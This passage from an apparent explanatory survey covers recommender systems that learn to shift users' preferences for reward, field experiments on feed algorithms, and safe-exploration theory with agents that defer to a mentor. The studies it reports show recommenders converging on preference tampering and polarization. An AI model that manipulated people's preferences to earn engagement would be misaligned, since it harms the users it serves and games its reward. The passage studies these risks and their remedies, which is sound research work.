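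A simpler policy earned about as much reward as the learned one. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations, then stuck with the one that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that the system converged on tampering even though a safer policy with similar rewards existed. But about three of the ten random articles would come from the opposing side, so the simpler policy also benefited from some accidental polarization.

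### Predicting and penalizing the shift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to use existing logs to estimate, before launch, how a new recommender will change users' preferences. They train a model to infer a user's changing preferences from what the user saw and chose. The model then simulates the user's future choices and preferences under the new recommender, one step at a time.

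The user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop with random recommendations serve as reference points for deciding which shifts are acceptable. The second approximates how tastes would change without the system's influence. The penalized recommender's reward gives equal weight to engagement as measured by the user's current preferences and by each of these two references.

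The method was tested on simulated users whose tastes gradually shifted to suit what they expected to see. The table shows the average total engagement when the recommenders trained directly on these users.

| Engagement judged by | Short-horizon | Long-horizon | Short-horizon, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
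| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system without the penalty got the most engagement, but what it showed users was worth about zero by their earlier preferences. Adding the penalty corrected this. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, although it was 30 percent.

A real company would have to rely on the learned model of its users. When the researchers did so, the model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one, giving the unpenalized long-horizon system a total of 8.9 on the three measures when the true total was 6.3. The method also requires a correct assumption about how people choose among items given their preferences, though it still worked fairly well when this assumption was somewhat wrong.

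### Which preferences should count?

Using the penalty means treating a person's earlier, uninfluenced preferences as worth protecting, which is a moral choice. This choice matters a great deal in the gossip example. The table shows how many plays there would be over 100 visits if a single set of preferences applied to every video, alongside the actual number.

| Standard | Always cooking | Always gossip |
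|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 50 | 30 |
| Preferences at each visit (actual plays) | 50 | 73.5 |
| Final preferences | 50 | 80 |
| Preferences without influence | 50 | 30 |

The first and last rows match only because this visitor's tastes would not have changed without the recommender. If friends would have got them interested in gossip anyway, only the last row would change.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight standards for judging systems that can change users' preferences, and find a flaw in each. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning normally judge each recommendation by the user's preferences at the time, which can reward them for changing those preferences. The paper gives the example of Bob, who at first values seeing a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he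 then values each further one at +100. Three in a row are worth 100 in total, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

Judging a system by the user's final preferences is an even weaker safeguard, because it completely ignores the earlier Bob's objections. Even a system that makes only one recommendation would score highest by changing his preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that training chatbots on human ratings resembles this approach, since people rate an answer after it may have persuaded them.

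A system that served Bob's initial preferences would protect him, but if he were already a believer when he started using it, it would act to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

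Judging a system by the preferences people would have developed without it allows for natural change but rules out improving on that change. This is a poor standard for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people. Carroll and colleagues therefore also consider a unanimity rule, which allows a policy only if every version of the person that could result prefers it to having no system. In cases like Bob's, however, the only policy this rule allows is to do nothing.

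We can't tell from the numbers alone which standard is right. If we replace gossip with classical music, the same table describes an acquired taste that the visitor may be grateful for. Google's bonus for new topics was meant to encourage this kind of change.

### Do the simulations assume what they show?

These studies are not evidence that real people respond in these ways, because the researchers programmed the influence themselves. Krueger and colleagues say that users in their news simulation shift "by construction," and Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarization rule. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues chose conditions under which a long-horizon system would manipulate its users.

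The simulations do show that standard algorithms can find and exploit such a response if it exists. Nobody programmed the political recommender to profile its users, then polarize them, then satisfy them, or configured population-based training to increase the shift.

Whether a real system would do the same depends on how strongly people respond and how far ahead the system looks. In the gossip example, if gossip starts with a play rate $g$ below cooking and each showing raises it by $d$, gossip makes up the initial loss after

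$$1 + \frac{2g}{d}$$

showings. With $g = 0.2$ and $d = 0.02$, that is 21. If each showing raised the rate by only 0.02 percentage points, it would be 2,001, or more than six months at ten videos a day. A system rewarded over a few weeks would then have no reason to invest in the taste.

### What field experiments have found

Experiments with real people mostly measure political attitudes, which are easier to survey than tastes in videos. They have found small effects or none.

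The clearest recent evidence of influence comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.21). That would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. Their party loyalty and their hostility to the other side did not measurably change.

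Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, probably because people kept following the accounts it had led them to, especially those of conservative activists. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts in that feed from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who spent the study on the algorithm. However, only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may have reacted differently from other users.

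A company that tests its influence by turning the recommender off may therefore find no effect, even if the recommender has already changed people. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from switching to a chronological feed. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) supports the idea that whom people follow affects their views. In its experiment, young American adults who were given incentives to follow progressive-minded video creators moved to the left in their policy views, though the incentives came from the researchers rather than from a platform's feed.

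*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment in which a browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. According to Northeastern University, people who saw more of these posts felt about 2 points cooler toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer felt about 2 points warmer.

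A longer trial found a similarly small effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. The rankings promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. On average, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points out of 100. The study found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

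*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on YouTube recommendations with nearly 9,000 people. Recommendations designed to create filter bubbles had little effect on participants' opinions. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of months of use.

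All these trials changed the feeds of a small share of users. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that people on social media affect one another, so the results depend on what everyone else sees. The same leakage hides the benefits of exploration in an ordinary A/B test. Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a whole platform changed its ranking, partly because creators would adapt.

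None of the experiments tested whether a recommender had learned to change people in order to earn more. X's algorithm increased engagement and shifted opinions, but the shift may have been a side effect of promoting popular posts. The evidence shows that feeds can influence people somewhat, but not whether the influence is strong enough for a long-horizon system to exploit.

### What each remedy gives up

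The simplest remedy is to reward the system only for immediate results. In the 2022 simulation, this reduced the unwanted shift but did not prevent it. It also leaves slow damage out of the reward. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately but erodes trust over time. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A short horizon is also hard to enforce. A company that runs several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement is selecting for long-term effects, much as population-based training does. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners among different copies of the environment, so that the delayed benefits of one learner's actions would go to the next learner. This largely worked in their simple tests but failed in the news simulation, where the copies had become so different that a policy suited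 to one could be wrong for another.

Another option is to reward the system according to a model of the user's earlier preferences and ignore later behavior. This removes the direct reward for changing the user, but the system can no longer follow preferences that change on their own. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the system and still gets few political recommendations. The system would be acting on outdated knowledge, which continual exploration is supposed to prevent.

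Penalties for changing users' preferences are meant to separate the drift a recommender causes from the drift that would happen anyway, but they reduce engagement and can block harmless changes. They also require a good estimate of what people would want without the system. The best evidence would come from keeping some people on random recommendations for months. The television service's random row can't provide it, because everyone who sees the row also gets personalized recommendations. A long-term random group would get much worse recommendations, since random choice did far worse than a learning system at both Yahoo and Onet. Even random recommendations influence people, because they reflect what the catalogue contains.

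A company could instead decide openly which influence it wants. Stray and colleagues, for example, chose rankings meant to reduce hostility. With these rankings, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so the commercial cost may be modest. However, people reported slightly fewer positive experiences. Someone also still has to decide which changes in people's attitudes count as improvements.

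## Exploration where a mistake cannot be undone

A company that dislikes the effects of a new ranking can usually go back to the old one, but some mistakes can't be reversed. Limits on recoverable loss let good results offset bad ones, so they are little help against such mistakes. If exploration never ends, even a tiny risk of an irreversible mistake each time can make one almost certain eventually.

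### How small risks add up

Suppose each exploratory act has a chance $q$ of causing irreversible harm. The chance that $n$ acts cause none is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is one in a million, this chance is 90 percent after 100,000 acts, 37 percent after a million and 0.7 percent after five million. As long as $q$ doesn't fall, it tends to zero, however small $q$ is.

A system can limit the chance of irreversible harm by exploring only a limited number of times. If each exploratory act causes such harm with probability $q$, then $n$ acts cause it with probability at most $nq$. The system can also make each act safer than the last, but the risk has to fall fast enough to keep the sum of the risks small.

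| Risk of each exploratory act | No harm in the first million acts | No harm ever |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 37% | 0% |
| One in a million, stopping after 100,000 acts | 90% | 90% |
| 1% divided by the number of the act | 87% | 0% |
| 1% divided by the square of that number | 98.4% | 98.4% |

The chance of never causing harm stays above zero only if the risks of all future acts add up to a finite total. In the third row the total is infinite, so the chance tends to zero, but this matters very little in practice because the chance would take roughly $10^{30}$ acts to fall to one half.

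Drift raises the risk of harm because the system has to explore more. In the earlier example of a fixed world, the system had to show the weaker video only about 170 times in a million visits. If each showing carries a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of harm is 0.02 percent. In the main example with drift, the best exploration rate was about 9 percent, which raises the chance of harm to about 9 percent over a million visits and 59 percent over ten million.

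In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. They base their theory of learning on the overall chance of avoiding one, which they calculate by multiplying the chances for each round. Each round's chance assumes that no catastrophe has happened yet, so the rounds need not be independent. Ordinary regret bounds don't protect against catastrophe, because a single one barely affects the average over a million rounds.

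### A standard that rewards relentless exploration

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent must keep taking such risks to meet one demanding standard of learning. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is its expected discounted future reward, scaled to the same range.

The agent has to do well in every computable environment, meaning any environment whose probabilities a program could calculate to any desired precision. These include environments that drift and environments with permanent traps. An agent with policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

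$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$, $V^*$ is the best value achievable from that point, and $V^\pi$ is the value of the agent's policy. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap between $V^*$ and $V^\pi$, averaged over time, tends to zero, so the agent may still act badly if it does so less and less often. A version of Thompson sampling for general environments meets this requirement.

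Both standards are lenient in one respect, because they compare the agent only with what is still possible. If it falls into a trap where every action earns nothing, no policy could do better from there, so it counts as optimal. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to this because driving well after a crash doesn't undo the crash. But the leniency makes the theorem stronger, because it shows that an agent has to explore recklessly even to meet standards that count it as optimal inside a trap.

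### Why the agent has to try everything

The theorem needs one assumption, called No Heaven, about the real environment. No course of action may have a value approaching 1, which would mean nearly perfect rewards from some point on. Perfect rewards can still occur infinitely often, for example at every other step.

The main step in the proof is a "try everything" lemma. Suppose an agent has pressed a red button twice without benefit and will never press it again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second computable environment is identical except that a third press brings perfect rewards forever. Since the agent never presses the button a third time, it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way. But in the second environment, the best achievable value is 1 whenever the button is within reach, while the agent's value stays below 1 by a margin that does not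 shrink to zero. The agent is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal.

The same argument works for any number of presses and any computable course of action. So if a recognizable situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try every such course of action from it infinitely often, for any given number of steps.

The rest of the proof concerns repeated risk. Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a particular course of action would cause the event, within a fixed number of steps, with probability above some fixed $\varepsilon$. The agent keeps taking that course of action, and each attempt multiplies the probability that the event has not yet happened by at most $1-\varepsilon$, so that probability tends to zero. Hence, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes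 inaccessible. The conclusion is slightly weaker for a weakly optimal agent. Either the event happens, or the situations that make it accessible stop making up a lasting share of all steps.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They note that the word fits an agent in the real world, which would have to lose much of its normal freedom before it could no longer come to harm, but not a chess program, which can't destroy itself anyway. The theorem also applies to events such as "a user dies because of a recommendation." It doesn't predict which of the two outcomes will occur.

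### A Bayesian agent that stops

An agent can avoid this outcome by deciding that further exploration isn't worthwhile. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but it has a 50 percent chance of never giving a reward. It has a 25 percent chance of giving 1 from the first step, and later starts are progressively less likely. The agent discounts rewards by 10 percent per step.

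If the agent always takes the safe action, the value is 0.5. If it tries the second action once at the start and returns to the safe one after a failure, the value is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

so it should explore. But suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that this action will ever pay is now only 1 in 103, and the value of any later trial is at most

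$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455.$$

That is below 0.5, so the agent never explores again. It accepts a small chance of missing perfect rewards forever, which an asymptotically optimal agent can't do. Cohen and colleagues point out that AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses optimally given its beliefs about all computable environments, may also stop exploring for this reason. They consider that reasonable.

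The agent can stop exploring only because a change becomes less likely over time. Suppose instead that at every step the second action has a 0.1 percent chance of starting to give rewards. After a failed trial, the chance that it has started passes 9.1 percent within 96 steps. Another trial is then worth more than never trying again, so the agent resumes exploring.

This kind of reasoning also offers limited protection against danger. If each trial had a 1 percent chance of permanently ending all rewards, the threshold would rise only from 9.1 to 10 percent, which would delay the trial by about ten steps. If the options keep changing, an agent could judge each such risk worth taking and still be almost certain to destroy itself eventually.

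### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The mentor could be a person or a trusted existing system. Mentee maintains beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy, and it estimates how much it would learn by following the mentor for different lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

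They prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero and that the value of Mentee's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proof requires that Mentee's initial beliefs give some probability to the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that rewards beyond some fixed horizon hardly matter.

Mentee defers less and less because the information it can gain is limited. An agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses can gain at most 10 bits of information about which is true. Mentee may have infinitely many hypotheses, but it weights them so that the total information it can gain is still finite. If its probability of deferring kept returning above some fixed level, it would eventually gain more than this total, which is impossible.

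In an experiment, agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid looking for rewards. Each square had a 20 percent chance of being a trap, which took away 30 points at every step after an agent entered it. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. The result shows that even a poor guide can be useful if it is safe. However, few real mentors know where every trap is, and the traps in this experiment never moved.

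Even with this guarantee, Mentee can enter a trap while exploiting if it wrongly generalizes from past experience. Like asymptotic optimality, the guarantee compares values only from the agent's current position, so it could hold even if Mentee were already in a trap.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses harm during exploitation with a pessimistic agent. The agent considers only its most probable models of the world, taking as many as it needs to reach a total probability of, say, 95 percent, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. Suppose it gives 60 percent probability to a model in which a new action earns 0.9, 36 percent to one in which the action earns nothing, and 4 percent to a third in which it earns 0.9. The average is about 0.58, so an agent that maximizes expected reward would prefer the new action to a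 safe one that earns 0.5. The pessimistic agent considers only the first two models, which together reach 96 percent, and takes the safe action because the new one could earn nothing.

If it is pessimistic enough, this agent will very probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if its designers never specified that event as dangerous. It also defers to the mentor less often over time. However, the calculations are intractable in general, and the mentor can still cause the event.

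### How far to trust the mentor

Delegating to an unsafe mentor only moves the risk. Cohen and colleagues recommend a pilot as the mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery. The mentor doesn't have to recognize every danger, because some dangerous sequences of actions are too complicated for a sensible person to carry out by accident.

Even a qualified mentor's reliability can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning. False alarms, which can usually be corrected, therefore rose from about 17 to 28 per 100 healthy cases.

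Mou and colleagues trained a system to track an expert's recent record and defer to the expert less when that record worsened. This improved accuracy in tests with simulated experts. But the system can observe the expert's accuracy only on cases it has referred, and only after someone has verified the answers. Once it stops referring cases to a tired expert, it can't tell whether the expert has recovered, so the expert may stay neglected, like the concert video.

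### An advisor who sometimes finds the best action

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a stronger guarantee for a narrower setting. The paper starts from two possible worlds. In one, action $a$ earns 1 at every step, and a single use of action $b$ leads to a state that earns nothing forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. Without outside information, no algorithm can do well in both, because trying the wrong action even once ends all future reward.

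Kosoy's agent can delegate a choice to an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must always have at least a small probability of taking the best action. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. It picks one by Thompson sampling and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates and learns from what the advisor does.

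If the agent plans over a horizon of $H$ steps, its regret is on the order of $H^{3/4}$ and it delegates on the order of $H^{1/4}$ times. If we ignore constants, which grow quickly with the number of hypotheses, a horizon of 10,000 steps would mean 10 delegations and an average loss of 10 percent. A horizon of 100 million steps would mean 100 delegations and an average loss of 1 percent.

This regret compares the agent with the best policy from the beginning, so it includes all the reward lost by falling into a trap. The agent also approaches the best possible performance, while Mentee is guaranteed only to match its mentor. But Kosoy assumes a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses, and the agent's settings must suit a horizon chosen in advance. Mentee can learn in far more general environments, even if its mentor never takes the best action.

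### What the theorem means for a recommender

The destruction theorem concerns agents that can't rule out any computable environment. A video service can ignore the possibility that showing a failed video one more time will bring perfect rewards forever. Epsilon-greedy and upper confidence bound methods aren't asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also gives no timescale, so an event that is certain to happen eventually might take longer than any company will last.

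A system that explores at random on a fixed share of visits keeps trying every item in its pool. If one of those items carries a steady risk of irreversible harm, the system will eventually cause that harm with probability 1, whether or not it meets any standard of optimality.

Most poor recommendations waste a few minutes of someone's time, but some harms could be permanent. A video that glorifies suicide might reach someone in crisis. An advertisement for a fraudulent investment could cost a person their savings, and one for a fake medicine could lead a patient to abandon treatment. Recommendations on a shared television might reveal someone's sexuality to a hostile family. These examples are hypothetical, and their probabilities would be hard to estimate.

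With millions of users, the expected number of such cases is more informative than the chance of at least one. At 10 million exploratory showings a month, a risk of one in a billion per showing would produce one case about every eight years, and a risk of one in 10 million would produce one a month. The right comparison is with the risk of the recommendation the user would otherwise have seen, since ordinary recommendations carry risks that would remain if exploration ended.

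A mistake can also be permanent for one user but not for the service. Someone who cancels a subscription because of a bad recommendation may never return. The company can treat the lost revenue as an ordinary cost and keep learning from its other users, but it can't offset a death in the same way.

### Removing actions before exploration

A service can also remove dangerous actions before it explores, as the television service did with its vetted pool of titles. If nothing left in the pool can cause a certain harm, $q$ is zero for that harm and exploration can continue forever. In the theorem's terms, the event is inaccessible from the start, which is what the designers of a recommender want.

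The protection depends on the filter, however. Suppose 1,000 new videos arrive each day, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and the filter catches 99 percent of the dangerous ones. A dangerous video then gets through every 100 days on average. The filter's mistakes keep accumulating as new items arrive, whereas in a fixed catalogue their number would be limited. An item can also become dangerous after approval, as when a manufacturer recalls a product.

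Whether an item is dangerous can depend on who sees it and what else they have seen. A dieting video may be harmless to most people but harmful to someone with an eating disorder, and a hundred such videos in a row may be worse than one. Cohen and Hutter argue that designers can't list every bad outcome in a sufficiently complex environment. A person could instead block dangerous actions as they arise, which Cohen and colleagues consider better than Mentee when that person can recognize the danger in time.

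### Can the agent ever stop asking?

Mentee defers to its mentor less and less often, even in some environments that keep changing, because it can learn the rule that governs the change. But the proof assumes that the mentor also follows a fixed rule and sees only the history that the agent sees. A real moderator might learn about a new scam from the news before it appears in that history, so asking the moderator could remain useful indefinitely.

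Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another. If the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions, the agent never asks about most of them and has to guess. A catalogue would present the same problem if its old items gave no information about the safety of new ones.

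The number of questions can fade if the mentor follows a fixed policy that is simple enough to learn, and if answers carry over to similar situations. The agent in Plaut and colleagues' paper asks when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the approach to agents that also have to earn high rewards. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, both the questions and the regret over $T$ steps are of the order of

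$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. In a million steps, ignoring constants, that is about 3 percent of steps for $n = 1$ but 53 percent for $n = 10$. With ten numbers, the share would not fall to 1 percent until $10^{44}$ steps. The method also requires perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which is still an open problem.

If the correct answers change over time, the agent's questions may never become rare. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies a learner that predicts labels while the correct rule changes. For a simple type of classifier, it proves a limit like the earlier one on regret, showing that mistakes can become rare only if the total drift grows more slowly than time. This holds even if the learner sees the correct answer after every prediction. Where mistakes are irreversible, the agent would have to ask before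 acting rather than make those mistakes.

Hanneke and colleagues also give a method that requests only some of the answers. Under steady drift, they bound the share of cases in which it requests an answer. This upper bound is constant over time and, apart from logarithmic factors, proportional to the square root of the speed of drift, so drift four times as fast would roughly double it. A better method might need fewer requests.

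Permanent supervision can still be practical. If a service adds 1,000 videos a day and shows each one 10,000 times, a person who checks every new video once makes one check per 10,000 showings. That rate would never fall, and the service would also need to recheck videos whose risks had changed.
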